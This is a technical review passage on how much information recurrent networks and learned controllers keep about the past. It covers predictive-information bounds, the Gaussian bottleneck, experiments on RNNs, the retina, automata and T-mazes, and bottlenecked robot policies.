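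A fixed-size hidden state is therefore a more serious limitation for text than for a coin. *L²M* (2025) proves that the size of the state a language model uses to store its history limits how much of the mutual information between past and future text the model can capture. The proof assumes that networks store distinct pieces of information in nearly perpendicular directions.

### How much memory does the best prediction need?

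A hidden state may need to carry more bits about the past than about the future to predict well. In a sequence where a 0 is always followed by a 1, and a 1 is followed by either symbol with equal probability, a predictor needs only the last symbol. That symbol has an entropy of 0.92 bits but carries only 0.25 bits about the future. The predictor can't drop the other 0.67 bits, because it would then sometimes confuse a 0 with a 1 and predict less well. *Way More Than the Sum of Their Parts* (2025) calls the 0.92 bits the statistical complexity of the sequence and the 0.67 bits its crypticity.

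*What Can a Recurrent State Safely Forget?* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) defines more exactly what a network can discard. A network can merge two hidden states without changing its predictions if both imply the same probabilities for every possible future. If the hidden state has d dimensions and k dimensions are needed to tell different futures apart, at most d − k directions can be removed locally without changing any prediction.

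One simulated memory stores a useful number alongside two coordinates of irrelevant noise. Shrinking all three coordinates by the same factor removed noise but also distorted the stored number, raising its error from 0.108 to 0.574. Shrinking only the irrelevant coordinates left the error at 0.108. A penalty that shrinks the whole hidden state can therefore destroy useful memory along with useless memory.

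To show that a network keeps more of the past than prediction requires, an experimenter has to know the smallest I_past that allows a given I_future, and that minimum is known for very few sequences.

### A sequence with a known optimum

Dong, Oktay and colleagues (2019), in *On Predictive Information in RNNs*, a preprint they revised in 2020, used one of these sequences. It records the position x of a particle on a damped spring that random forces keep kicking. At each time step of length Δ, the position and the velocity v change as follows:

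x′ = x + vΔ

v′ = (1 − ΓΔ)v − ω²xΔ + random kick

Here Γ sets the damping and ω the stiffness of the spring. The current position and velocity contain all the information the past carries about the future. Storing both exactly would take infinitely many bits, so a predictor with limited memory has to divide its bits between them. Palmer, Marre and colleagues (2013) used the same process to study the eye in *Predictive information in a sensory population*, and calculated how much this division matters. A memory of 0.42 bits gives 0.40 bits about the next step if it mostly describes the position, but only 0.18 bits if it mostly describes the velocity.

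The past and future of this process are jointly Gaussian, and for such variables the bottleneck problem has an exact solution, the Gaussian information bottleneck, which Chechik and colleagues derived in 2005. The best representation is a linear projection of the past with Gaussian noise added. When β is small, the best representation keeps nothing. As β grows, the projection first includes the combination of past values that best predicts the future, then the next best, and so on.

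If the past and the future are single numbers with correlation ρ, the best possible trade-off is

I_future = I_past − ½ log₂[ ρ² + (1 − ρ²) · 2^(2 I_past) ]

With ρ = 0.9, a memory that keeps one bit about the past can contain at most 0.67 bits about the future. The maximum rises to 1.03 bits when the memory keeps two bits and 1.15 when it keeps three, and it can't exceed 1.2 bits however large the memory is.

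### What the networks kept

Dong and colleagues trained a plain recurrent network, a GRU (gated recurrent unit) and an LSTM (long short-term memory) to predict the next position. The GRU and LSTM have gates, which are learned functions that control how much of the old state the network overwrites. Each network had 32 tanh units and trained on an unlimited supply of simulated sequences.

To keep the information finite, Dong and colleagues added Gaussian noise of a known width to the hidden state and measured the noisy copy, z. They trained some networks without noise and added it only for the measurement. Other networks computed their output from z throughout training. They estimated how much information z carried about the previous 18 positions and the next 18 at many noise levels.

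At a given I_past, the networks trained without noise had much less I_future than the best possible representation, so part of what z retained about the past was useless for prediction. The networks trained with noise came close to the optimum. LSTMs were less efficient than the simpler networks, which surprised Dong and colleagues. They suggest that LSTMs may be harder to optimise.

At the same noise level, networks trained with noise had more information about both the past and the future than networks trained without it. They were more efficient because a larger share of the information that survived the noise was useful for prediction.

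Networks trained to pick out the true later positions from among false ones, up to 30 steps ahead, reached about the same trade-off as networks trained to predict the next position. This similarity may be specific to the oscillator, where a state that predicts one step ahead as well as possible already contains all the available information about later steps. Dropout lowered the information that networks extracted but didn't bring them closer to the optimum.

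### How reliable are the estimates?

For I_past, Dong and colleagues could calculate bounds directly, because they knew the distribution of z for any given past: a Gaussian centred on the hidden state. For K sequences with pasts x₁ to x_K and noisy states z₁ to z_K, both bounds are averages of

log₂ [ p(zᵢ|xᵢ) / average over j of p(zᵢ|xⱼ) ]

Including the sequence's own past in the denominator's average gives a lower bound, and leaving it out gives an upper bound. The two bounds converge as K grows. With batches of 4,096 sequences, the lower bound can't exceed 12 bits.

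The distribution of z for a given future has no such formula, so they estimated I_future with InfoNCE. Its critic soon began to memorise the training pairs, so they stopped training when the estimate on a validation set stopped improving and reported results from a separate test set.

They also ran the estimators on the optimal representations, and the estimates matched the true values given by the Gaussian formula. This test was easier than the real task because the optimal representations are linear and the networks' hidden states are not. Czyż and colleagues showed that warping data can lower the estimates from learned critics even when the true information is unchanged. An underestimate of I_future would make a network look more wasteful than it is. But the same method gave nearly optimal results for networks of the same design trained with noise, so estimation error probably doesn't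 explain the whole gap.

### What does noise added after training measure?

The choice of noise is a bigger problem than the estimators. Suppose a hidden state has two units, one useful for prediction and one useless, whose activations both have a standard deviation of 1. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.5, each unit carries 1.16 bits. If we multiply the useful unit by 4, divide the useless one by 4, and adjust the weights that read them to compensate, the noiseless network makes the same predictions. But with the same noise, the useful unit now carries 3.0 bits and the useless one 0.16. The network looks far more efficient, although only the scale of its activations has changed.

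Training with noise rewards a network for representing useful information on a large scale, since the noise would otherwise obscure it, but ordinary training doesn't. The gap that Dong and colleagues found therefore shows that in ordinary networks, useless details of the past vary on a large enough scale to remain detectable despite the noise. It doesn't show that ordinary networks retain more of the past than networks trained with noise, since without noise the information can be infinite in both.

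Even in the networks trained with noise, the limit applies only to what the output can use. The formula for the distribution of z is valid only if h has no noise, so the noise is not added to the state that the network carries to the next step. That state may still contain details that are missing from z.

Limiting the output's information in this way did help when data were scarce. Dong and colleagues repeated the experiment on drawings recorded as sequences of pen movements, for which nobody knows the optimal trade-off. With 100 drawings of sheep for training, I_future stopped rising once I_past reached about 6 bits, and networks with intermediate amounts of past information produced the best new drawings. In a separate test with 11 kinds of object, noise improved predictions for unseen drawings when there were 100 training examples per kind. The benefit shrank with more data, but even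 with 5,000 examples per kind, adding a lot of noise did not noticeably worsen predictions.

### The comparison with the salamander retina

Dong and colleagues contrast their ordinary networks with nerve cells in the salamander retina, which Palmer and colleagues had found to be nearly optimal on the same kind of sequence. Palmer and colleagues showed a piece of retina a dark bar that moved like the particle on the spring. They recorded which of 53 ganglion cells, the cells that send the eye's signals to the brain, fired in each sixtieth of a second. To measure information about the future, they had to show the same future many times, so they constructed 30 futures and 100 different pasts leading up to each.

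One group of five cells carried 0.11 bits about the past. A group with that much information about the past can carry at most 0.097 bits about the future, and this one reached 0.98 ± 0.39 of that limit. Each of the 53 cells belonged to at least one group that came close to its limit.

This is weaker evidence of a difference between brains and networks than it appears. The error range runs from about 60% of the limit to well above it. The result also concerns only the best groups containing a given cell, and many other groups were not close to the limit. Nerve cells are noisy, so the fairer comparison is with the networks trained with noise, which were also nearly optimal.

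### Sequences from known automata

Another way to get a known optimum is to generate sequences from a small automaton, a machine with a few states that emits a symbol each time it moves between them. *Probabilistic Deterministic Finite Automata and Recurrent Networks, Revisited* (Marzen and Crutchfield, 2019) did this with over 1,000 automata of up to four states. In these automata, the current state and the symbol emitted determine the next state, so a predictor can usually work out the state from past symbols and then needs to remember only that state.

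One example is the Even Process, in which 1s always occur in even-length runs between 0s. In state A, the automaton emits a 0 and stays there, or emits a 1 and moves to state B, with equal probability. In state B it always emits a 1 and returns to A. A single recurrent unit can track the state exactly with the rule

h′ = x(1 − h)

where x is the latest symbol. A 0 resets h to 0, and each 1 flips it. The state has an entropy of 0.92 bits, while the past grows by 0.67 bits with every symbol.

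Marzen and Crutchfield trained LSTMs on 2,500 symbols from each automaton and tested them on the next 2,500. They compared the LSTMs with linear models of the last few symbols and with reservoir computers, which are recurrent networks with fixed random weights and a trained output. On average, accuracy fell short of the best possible by 3.9% for LSTMs, 4.0% for reservoirs and 6.5% for linear models. With the best network size for each automaton, the largest shortfall was 4.6% for LSTMs and 9.7% for reservoirs. On a similar three-state automaton, almost all the predictors also used more bits than the optimal predictor.

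Those bits, however, measure the entropy of the predictor's guesses, not the information in its hidden state. A network could keep a complete record of the past and still score perfectly if it guessed correctly. Accuracy can also be a poor test of memory. In the Even Process, always guessing 1 is right two thirds of the time, and no predictor can do better, because knowing the state improves the predicted probabilities without changing the best guess.

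Marzen and Crutchfield point out that methods that infer the automaton directly can predict optimally from far less data. Those methods assume that a small automaton produced the sequence, which is true here. The results show that LSTMs don't reliably find the simplest sufficient memory from a few thousand symbols, even when one unit would be enough.

### Networks trained only to remove noise

A network may also keep predictive information when prediction isn't its task. In *Prediction emerges in RNNs trained for perception*, Gupta and Tabas (2026) trained GRUs to remove noise from 700 compositions by Bach. The input at each step marked each of the 12 pitch classes as sounding (1) or not (0), with Gaussian noise added. The networks had to recover the current notes and were never trained to predict the next ones. Gupta and Tabas then froze the networks and trained a linear readout to predict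 the next notes from their hidden states.

When the noise had a standard deviation between 0.15 and 0.4, this readout from the hidden state of networks with at least 32 units did better than a linear model that received the current notes without any noise. It did no better than the linear model at lower noise levels and did worse at higher ones. In a 64-unit network at a noise level of 0.25, the readout still did worse than a network trained on prediction from the start.

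Gupta and Tabas explain the range by how much a single observation reveals. If each pitch class is equally likely to be on or off, one noisy observation is enough to identify all 12 values correctly more than 99% of the time at a noise level of 0.15, so the network hardly needs the past. At 0.4 the figure is about 26%, and beyond that the observations reveal too little for the network to learn the structure of the music. Knowing what is likely to come next helps to identify the notes only between these two levels.

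The readout score measures how much information a linear decoder can use, not mutual information in bits. A linear readout of the hidden state could also beat a linear model of the current notes without any memory of earlier ones, because the hidden state can contain nonlinear combinations of the current notes, such as whether two of them sound together. The experiment measured only the information the networks kept about the next notes, so it doesn't show whether they discarded the rest of the past.

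### Memory that shrinks towards the end of a sequence

Kopp, Pernkopf and Geiger (2026), in *Compression Through Time*, measured how the information in a recurrent state changes from one time step to the next. Their LSTMs classified whole sequences instead of predicting them. The hidden state h had ten units in the main experiments, and each unit was either −1 or 1, so they could estimate the entropy of h by counting how often each combination of values occurred. This entropy here equals the information h carries about the sequence so far.

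On several datasets, the entropy rose at first, then fell over the last time steps. Kopp and colleagues argue that the classification loss rewards merging the states within each class at the final step, and that the merging spreads to earlier steps because the network applies the same weights throughout and can't easily detect when the sequence is about to end. To test this, they gave some networks an extra input that signalled the end of a 150-step sequence.

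| Signal for the end | Entropy at step 140 | Entropy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 bits | 3.5 bits |
| Last step only | 5.2 bits | 3.4 bits |
| Last ten steps | 5.3 bits | 2.5 bits |

With the signal, the networks kept more information until the end and then discarded it, as the explanation predicts. They also learned the task in fewer epochs. In further experiments on one synthetic and three real datasets, networks with higher average entropy tended to be more accurate. The correlation was significant in five of eight cases, with values between 0.31 and 0.45. Kopp and colleagues note that these networks were too small for their tasks, so discarding information may have left them without memory they needed.

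However, an LSTM also carries a second vector, the cell state, from step to step, and these networks didn't reduce it to single bits. A fall in the entropy of h therefore shows that less information reaches the next layer at that step, but the cell state may still hold what h has lost.

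## What do the hidden states of learned controllers keep?

The hidden states of learned controllers keep much of what an agent needs to know about its situation, and often far more than it needs to choose its actions. In one maze, an agent can act perfectly by remembering a single bit, but the best agents' hidden states carried about 6.5 bits of information about their situation. Training usually reduced information about variables irrelevant to the task, but didn't remove it.

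Unlike a network that predicts a sequence, a controller needs only the parts of the past that will affect its actions, and those actions affect what it observes next.

### Partial observability and the belief

The state of an environment is everything about the present that affects what happens next. An environment is partially observable if a single observation does not reveal its state. For example, a robot in a corridor of identical doors can't tell from one camera image which door it faces. It has to combine the image with what it saw and did earlier.

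The belief b is the probability distribution over the current state given all past observations and actions. After an action a and a new observation o′, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

b′(s′) ∝ P(o′|s′) Σₛ P(s′|s,a) b(s)

The sum predicts the state after the action, and the factor in front of it corrects the prediction using the new observation. Dividing by the total makes the probabilities add up to one.

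Suppose a stationary robot is equally likely to be at door A or door B, and its sensor identifies the door correctly 80% of the time. One reading of "A" raises the probability of A to 80%, and a second raises it to 94%. The robot can compute the second update from the 80% and the new reading, without remembering the first reading.

The belief is enough to choose the optimal action because the past affects the future only through the current state. The expected reward for an action and the probabilities of the next observations both depend on the history only through the belief. The update rule computes the next belief from the current belief, the action and the new observation, so the same is true at every later step. Two histories with the same belief therefore have the same best action.

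A recurrent network's structure is suited to tracking the belief, since it also computes its new state from the old one, the last action and the latest observation. Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) proved in *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* that even a linear recurrence can do this exactly if every action has a certain outcome and never takes two different states to the same one. The recurrence stores the logarithm of an unnormalised probability for each state, so each observation adds to these logarithms instead of multiplying the probabilities. In the doors example, each reading of "A" multiplies the odds by 4, which adds log 4 to the log odds.

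If the environment departs from its regular moves with a small probability proportional to ε, a similar linear memory identifies the wrong state at a long-run rate of order ε log(1/ε). According to Zhao and colleagues, the best nonlinear method has an error rate of the same order. These results prove that suitable weights exist, but not that training produces them.

### How little memory is enough?

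The belief is sufficient, but it can contain a lot of information that never affects an action. *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation Under Partial Observability* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) works out the least memory a recurrent controller needs to reproduce a given expert's behaviour.

In the main example, a robot sees two cues. One shows which of two ways to grasp an object, and the other shows which of two slots to put it in. The robot then waits, grasps, waits again and places the object. The expert waits the same way whatever the cues were, so the current action requires no memory during either wait. But the robot must remember 2 bits until it grasps, because both cues determine later actions. After the grasp it needs 1 bit, for the slot, and after the placement it needs none.

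Li and colleagues generalise this by defining when two histories can share a memory state. Both must have the same latest observation and the same current expert behaviour, and they must remain compatible after any actions and observations that could follow both. Continuations that could follow only one history don't count, so memory doesn't have to keep information that a later observation will supply before it is needed. For example, histories with different slots can share a state if a display will show the slot again before the robot needs it.

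If history A is compatible with B and B with C, A is often compatible with C. When this always holds, the histories fall into classes, and remembering only the class achieves the minimum at every step. When it doesn't, the problem is harder. For example, if B is compatible with both A and C but they conflict with each other, B can share a state with either but not with both at once. If the three histories are equally likely, the minimum can be 0.92 bits, compared with the 1.58 bits needed to tell them all apart.

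Li and colleagues then trained controllers whose only memory was a discrete code, and penalized the information in that code. In one task, the robot handled an object whose hidden mass took one of up to 512 values. The mass changed the arm's movements but not the expert's choices, so the task required no memory during the grasp. The codes carried at most 0.10 bits at that stage, and the robot succeeded in 91% to 99% of trials. A code that also had to identify the mass carried up to 8.71 bits.

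In the task with two cues, a version with extra training signals about future behaviour carried 2.03 to 2.09 bits before the grasp and 1.00 afterwards. Learned memory can come close to the minimum, but these controllers were trained under explicit pressure to store little and had help in learning what to remember. Learning was also unreliable over long delays. In a standard memory test, none of the 32 runs that had to hold two or three bits for 100 steps retained enough information.

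Low measured memory can also be misleading. Li and colleagues measured a discrete readout of an ordinary GRU on the task with two cues and found only 1.06 bits, although the task requires 2. The rest was in the continuous hidden state, which the readout didn't cover. A robot can store information outside the network too, for example by holding its arm differently after different cues. A low figure therefore means little until the experimenter has checked that the measured memory is sufficient for the task and that nothing else carries the missing information.

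### Hidden states as value gradients

In *Hidden States as Value Gradients*, Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven (2026) argue instead that in continuous control, the hidden state needs to represent only how the best achievable future cost would change if the environment's state shifted slightly in each direction. This is the gradient of the value function, which control theorists call the co-state. If a cart has drifted to the left of its target, for example, the gradient indicates how much a small move to the right would reduce that cost.

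The two accounts are compatible because the gradient is a function of the belief, so a memory that tracks the belief also contains the gradient. In the standard case of linear dynamics, quadratic costs and Gaussian noise, the ideal hidden state is the best estimate of the environment's state multiplied by a fixed invertible matrix. Mutual information doesn't change under invertible transformations, so here it can't show whether a network represents the estimate or the gradient.

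Leeftink and colleagues therefore tested how well a linear decoder could recover the optimal gradient from the hidden state. Their networks controlled a simulated oscillator with two variables but observed only one of them. As a baseline, they used a linear decoder given the true state, which accounted for 87% of the variance in the gradient. Of the six cell types trained on reward alone, only S6 clearly exceeded this baseline, at 91%. LSTMs scored 73%, and the other four types were close to the baseline.

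They then added a loss that pulled the hidden state towards the gradient computed by the critic, a second network that estimates future reward. This raised the score for GRUs to 95% and put five of the six cell types above the standard, so the training objective mattered more than the cell type. A score above the standard means that the hidden state has the information in a form that a linear decoder can use, not that it has more information than the true state, which determines the gradient on an optimal path.

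### Recurrent Q-learning and the belief

In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) measured how much information agents' hidden states carry about the belief when the agents were not trained to track it. They used recurrent Q-learning, which trains a network to estimate the Q-function. For each history and action, the Q-function gives the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and behaves optimally afterwards, with later rewards counting for less. The training target is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. During training, the agent takes a random action 20% of the time and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimate.

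They compared five types of recurrent cell: LSTM, GRU, the minimal gated unit (MGU), and two bistable cells designed for long-lasting memory (BRC and nBRC). They trained each type four times in each environment. At intervals during training, they collected 10,000 pairs of hidden states and beliefs and estimated the mutual information between the two with MINE, which trains a network to distinguish real pairs from shuffled ones.

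Three of the environments were T-shaped mazes. A signal in the first cell indicates whether the treasure lies up or down at the far end of a corridor. The signal then disappears, and all corridor cells look the same until the junction. Finding the treasure earns a reward of 4, and bumping into a wall brings a penalty of 0.1. Two mazes had corridors of length 50 and 100, and the third was a stochastic version of the shorter one that sometimes moved the agent in a random direction.

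In the other two environments, the agent walked towards a mountain top and observed only a noisy measurement of its altitude. In the "varying" version, it also didn't know which of four directions it was facing at the start. The belief has no exact formula in these environments, so Lambrechts and colleagues approximated it with a set of simulated states and extended MINE to accept such sets.

In the deterministic mazes, the agent can always work out where it is, so the belief assigns probability 1 to a single state. The shorter maze has 102 states in which the agent can still act, 51 positions for each of the two treasure locations. An optimal agent visits them equally often, so the belief has an entropy of log₂ 102, or 6.67 bits, which is the maximum possible mutual information. The best agents reached an estimated mutual information of about 6.5 bits. In the longer maze, the maximum is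 7.66 bits and the best agents reached about 7.0.

Agents with more estimated information about the belief also tended to earn more reward.

| Environment | Linear correlation with return | Rank correlation with return |
|---|---|---|
| T-Maze, length 50 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| T-Maze, length 100 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Stochastic T-Maze, length 50 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Mountain Hike | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Varying Mountain Hike | 0.60 | 0.62 |

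These correlations combine all cell types and stages of training. Both quantities rise as an agent learns, so a positive correlation doesn't show that the information causes the reward. Within individual cell types, the linear correlation ranged from 0.29 for LSTMs in the stochastic maze to 0.93 for nBRCs in the short deterministic one.

The agent's behaviour also affects how much information there is to measure. An untrained agent that keeps walking into a wall never leaves the first cell, where the belief has only two possible values, so its hidden state can't carry more than 1 bit about the belief, however good its memory. Part of the rise in mutual information during training could come from the agent visiting more of the maze.

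Lambrechts and colleagues largely answered this objection, though only for GRUs, by measuring the same networks while some or all of the actions were random. With entirely random actions, the mix of situations stays the same throughout training, but the estimated information still rose, so the networks themselves must have changed.

The cause of the rise is less certain. In exact arithmetic, even an untrained network would almost always retain everything about the belief, and the rise would mean only that the belief became easier for MINE to detect. But computers round numbers, which can erase a weak signal. If an untrained network halves the trace of the first signal at every step, the trace shrinks by a factor of about 10¹⁵ over 50 steps, and single-precision arithmetic may lose it. Learning to preserve the signal could then actually increase the information in the hidden state.

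### 6.67 bits and a one-bit cue

An agent can solve the maze with less than 6.67 bits of memory. It can walk right until it sees the junction and then turn in the direction the signal indicated. By Li's definition, the minimal memory for this policy is 1 bit from the first corridor cell until the turn. The other 5.67 bits of the belief describe the agent's position, which doesn't affect its actions because it can see the junction when it gets there.

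Lambrechts and colleagues report that no agent they trained reached the maximum return in either deterministic maze with less than about 5 bits. The task does not require that much, since an agent with only the one useful bit would also get the maximum return.

The extra bits may be useful, because the networks learned to predict reward as well as to choose actions. With the discount factor of 0.98, the best achievable return is about 1.46 at the start of the corridor and 4 at the junction. To predict these values accurately, a network must keep track of how far it has come. It needs the whole belief to estimate the Q-function exactly at every step. Lambrechts and colleagues note that the Q-function generally requires more information about the history than the optimal policy does.

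The hidden states were therefore far from minimal for acting, but the result doesn't show whether they were minimal for the networks' training task. A test of that would also have to measure what the hidden state retains beyond the belief, which the mutual information between the two doesn't include. If two exploring agents reach the same cell, one directly and one after several detours, they have the same belief, but their hidden states may still differ because of the route.

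### Variables that never matter

Lambrechts and colleagues came closer to such a test by adding variables that were irrelevant to reward and action. They gave the agent noisy observations of one or four numbers that drifted at random, independently of everything else in the environment. They then measured separately how much information the hidden state held about the relevant and irrelevant parts of the belief.

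During training, GRUs gained information about the relevant part and lost information about the irrelevant part, in the maze of length 50 and on the mountain. In the maze, both changes continued long after the agent had found the optimal policy. Most other cell types behaved similarly. BRCs were an exception in the maze, where they didn't lose information about irrelevant variables even when there was only one. With four irrelevant variables, neither BRCs nor LSTMs reached a near-optimal return.

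Even after the fall, the GRUs in the maze with four irrelevant variables had more estimated information about those variables than about the relevant part of the belief. Lambrechts and colleagues attribute this to the high entropy of the irrelevant variables. Evidently, the networks had reduced the irrelevant information but were still far from a minimal memory.

Some of this information may come from the latest observation rather than from memory of earlier ones. The network receives a new observation of every irrelevant variable at each step, and that observation alone reveals a lot about the current belief. Halfway along the corridor, the standard formulas for Gaussian variables give about 3 bits per variable, or 12 bits for four. A hidden state that kept only a clear trace of the latest input could therefore have more information about the irrelevant variables than the 6.67 bits available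 about the relevant ones.

This experiment supports the idea that training for control favours relevant information. It is stronger evidence than a fall in total information would be, because it measures relevant and irrelevant information separately. It is also consistent with Saxe and colleagues' finding that information about useless inputs eventually fell in a linear network. But a fall in a MINE estimate may again mean that the irrelevant variables became harder to detect, not that the network lost information about them.

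Lambrechts and colleagues repeated their main result across five cell types and five environments, with four runs each. Studies that used other measures support the broader claim that hidden states track unobserved parts of the environment. Mikulik and colleagues (2020), whom Lambrechts and colleagues cite, found a close correspondence between the hidden states of agents trained on many related tasks and the statistics an optimal agent would track. In the oscillator experiment by Leeftink and colleagues, a linear decoder recovered 81% to 96% of the variance in the true state from the hidden states of agents trained on reward alone. These studies don't replicate the 6.5 bits, the correlations with return or the fall in irrelevant information.

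### Evolved pole balancers

An earlier study, *Information Bottleneck in Control Tasks with Recurrent Spiking Neural Networks* (Candadai Vasu and Izquierdo, 2017), examined how information changes between the stages of a controller. It used an evolutionary algorithm to find small networks that could balance a pole on a moving base. Each network received input about the pole from seven sensors and had two recurrent neurons, which communicated by brief spikes, as nerve cells do. Of 100 evolutionary runs, 99 produced a network that scored over 99% of the maximum.

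Candadai Vasu and Izquierdo measured how much information the ten best networks carried about the pole's angle and angular velocity and the agent's position and velocity. They divided all values into bins of width 0.01. Information about these variables fell from the neurons' internal potentials to their firing rates, then rose in the motor units, which receive the firing rates. They conclude that controllers first filter information and then expand it, contrary to the bottleneck theory of feedforward networks. They attribute the expansion to the motor units' effect on the environment.

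The rise is consistent with the data-processing inequality. A motor unit averages its input over time, so its state at one moment can reflect many earlier firing rates. That state can therefore carry more information than the rates at that moment, but not more than their whole history, even though the motor units affect what happens next. The binning could also cause the rise, because the same bin width can be coarse for one quantity and fine for another. The study shows that information measured at a single moment needn't fall from stage to stage in a recurrent controller, but it's weak evidence about how much each stage discards.

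Candadai Vasu and Izquierdo also found that the neurons' potentials carried more information about the pole's angle within a single trial than across all 16 trials combined. They infer that the same potential can correspond to different angles in different trials. That is plausible for a network with memory, but the difference could also come from sample size. A single trial has one sixteenth as many samples, and estimates based on counting tend to be too high when there are fewer samples.

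### Does reinforcement learning have a compression phase?

Pei and Hou (2019), in *Learning Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, report that agents learning to play Atari games show the same two phases as the 2017 experiment. Their agents used an actor-critic method, in which the actor chooses actions and the critic estimates future reward. At intervals, Pei and Hou took a batch of game screens and used MINE to estimate I(X;T), where X is the screen and T is the representation the network computes from it. In Pong, the estimate first rose and then fell, and both changes happened sooner when they trained the agent with an explicit information penalty.

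Measuring mutual information has the same problems in learned controllers as in image classifiers, because the standard agent computes T from X without noise and MINE can be badly wrong on raw images.

Reinforcement learning adds another problem, because the agent's play determines which screens it sees. Suppose a beginner sees 1,000 different screens, a skilled player who repeats one successful strategy sees only 250, and each player sees their screens equally often. I(X;T) would fall by 2 bits even if the network retained every detail of every screen. The curves for Pong are therefore weak evidence of a compression phase. Measuring the network on the same set of screens throughout training would remove this effect, but none of the later studies of controllers described here tests for a compression phase.

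### Actors and critics

If predicting reward requires more information than choosing actions, a network trained only to act should keep less information than one trained to estimate value. Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, compared agents whose actor and critic share a representation with agents whose actor and critic have separate ones. They trained the agents on a limited set of levels from each game and estimated mutual information with a nearest-neighbour method.

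The table shows how the estimates changed when agents trained with a standard algorithm on the Procgen games had separate representations for the actor and critic. T and T′ are the representations at two successive steps.

| Information measured | Actor | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Between T and the identity of the training level | −20% | +35% |
| Between T and future reward | +37% | +41% |
| Between the pair (T, T′) and the action taken | +23% | −48% |
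| Between T and T′ | −96% | +324% |

The separate actor had more information about actions and almost none that linked one step to the next. The critic had much more information linking consecutive steps, and more about which level it was in.

Garcin and colleagues explain the difference with an example. An agent on an assembly line inspects parts one at a time and accepts or rejects each one. The smallest representation that allows perfect decisions has two values, "accept" and "reject", and the current value carries no information about the next part. But expected reward also depends on how many parts are left, so a critic needs to represent that number. In the T-Maze, likewise, position matters for predicting reward but not for choosing the next move.

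They also prove a bound on how much better an agent does on its training levels than on new ones. The bound grows with the square root of the actor's information about the level's identity. With 200 training levels, it limits the gap to 23% of the largest possible difference in return, even for an actor that identifies every level perfectly. But the bound can't hold for every learned actor. An actor could memorise the right action for each situation in its training levels and always accept in new ones. If every training level had the same share of defective parts, the actor's representation would carry no information about the level, but the actor would still fail on new levels.

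Garcin and colleagues found the same specialisation in three algorithms and in both discrete and continuous tasks, so it doesn't seem to depend on one training method. The exact percentages are less certain, because nearest-neighbour estimates can be far too low when only a few of a representation's many coordinates carry the dependence. Separating the actor from the critic may change how many coordinates carry it.

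These agents also chose each action from the current observation alone, so the results concern representations of the present rather than memory. They still bear on a prediction by Lambrechts and colleagues, who expected hidden states in actor-critic methods to resemble those in Q-learning because the value function of an improving policy approaches the optimal one. That is a good reason to expect a similar memory in the critic. But a separate actor doesn't have to predict value, so it could discard the 5.67 bits about position from its hidden state and still make the correct turn.

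## Can a controller be built so that the information it uses is bounded?

A designer can limit the average information a controller uses by placing a noisy encoder between its observations and its actions. The encoder turns the input X, which may be the current state or a history of observations, into a random code Z, and the controller chooses its actions based on Z alone. Training maximises reward minus a penalty proportional to an upper bound on I(X;Z). Such controllers often earn less reward under training conditions but perform better with noisy sensors and in changed surroundings. The bound is only an average over the situations sampled, and it doesn't identify which information the controller uses.

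### The variational upper bound

The penalty is the upper bound introduced earlier for random layers. The encoder defines p(z|x), but calculating p(z), the distribution of codes over all inputs, would mean averaging over every possible input. The variational bound therefore replaces p(z) in the definition of mutual information with a fixed distribution r(z):

I(X;Z) = E[ log₂ p(z|x) / r(z) ] − D[ p(z) ‖ r(z) ]

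The Kullback-Leibler divergence D is never negative, so dropping the last term leaves an upper bound, the average over x of D[ p(z|x) ‖ r(z) ].

The encoder usually outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each coordinate of the code, and r is a standard normal distribution. Each coordinate then adds ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²) nats to the penalty. The penalty is zero for an encoder that ignores its input and always outputs μ = 0 and σ = 1.

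A low value of this bound is much better evidence that the code retains little about the input than a low estimate from MINE or InfoNCE, which may only mean that the critic missed the dependence. Each divergence in the bound comes from a formula, so the only sampling error is in the average over inputs. If that average is 0.1 bits and a yes-or-no property of the input is equally likely to be either, no decoder can guess it correctly from the code more than about 68% of the time. The same limit applies to guesses made from the action, since the controller computes the action from the code.

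### One bit per step for 100 steps

Suppose the encoder adds Gaussian noise of variance 1/3 to a signal of variance 1. The most information it can carry is

½ log₂(1 + 1 ÷ 1/3) = ½ log₂ 4 = 1 bit

The variational bound gives 1.03 bits if r is standard normal, and exactly 1 bit if r has variance 4/3, the variance of the signal plus the noise.

With a limit of 1 bit per step, the codes can carry up to 100 bits over an episode of 100 steps if the signals are independent. If the signal is the same number at every step, the readings mostly repeat one another. Averaging them reduces the noise variance to 1/300 of the signal variance, so together they carry at most ½ log₂ 301, or about 4.1 bits.

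With a fixed reference distribution r, the per-step bounds add up to 100 bits in both cases. If r instead predicts each code from the previous one, the total for the repeated signal falls to about 41 bits, because the bound is still 1 bit for the first reading but only 0.4 bits for each later one.

### Task-driven policies

Pacelli and Majumdar (2020), in *Learning Task-Driven Control Policies via Information Bottlenecks*, trained simulated robots to use as little information about the state as possible. Their recurrent encoder combined the latest observation with the previous code. For comparison, they trained a controller of the same design without an information penalty, using policy gradient, a standard method that adjusts a policy to improve its performance.

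In the first task, a robot had five steps to reach a target between a wall and a lava pit. In the second, a robot had to use camera images to move to where a ball would land. In the third, a robot arm had to use a depth image to lift a mug. Lower numbers are better throughout the table.

| Task and conditions | Ordinary policy | Task-driven policy |
|---|---|---|
| Lava, training (cost) | 31.0 | 36.2 |
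| Lava, very noisy position sensor (cost) | 172.4 | 37.4 |
| Ball, training (distance from ball) | 0.09 m | 0.18 m |
| Ball, noisy images (distance from ball) | 1.24 m | 0.21 m |
| Mug, training (failed lifts) | 10.7% | 9.4% |
| Mug, any rotation (failed lifts) | 18.2% | 13.2% |
| Mug, wider range of positions (failed lifts) | 36.7% | 35.8% |

The task-driven lava robot hardly needed its sensor. Wherever it started, it moved left until the wall stopped it, then moved right to the target. In the mug task, the penalty helped with new rotations of the mug, which matter little for lifting it. It did not help with new positions, even though position matters a great deal for that task.

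These results support the claim of robustness, but they don't establish how little information the controllers used. Pacelli and Majumdar penalised a MINE estimate, which tends to be too low, and they note that their theoretical guarantee requires an overestimate. They also chose the policy with the lowest estimate among those with an acceptable cost, which favours policies whose information use MINE happened to underestimate.

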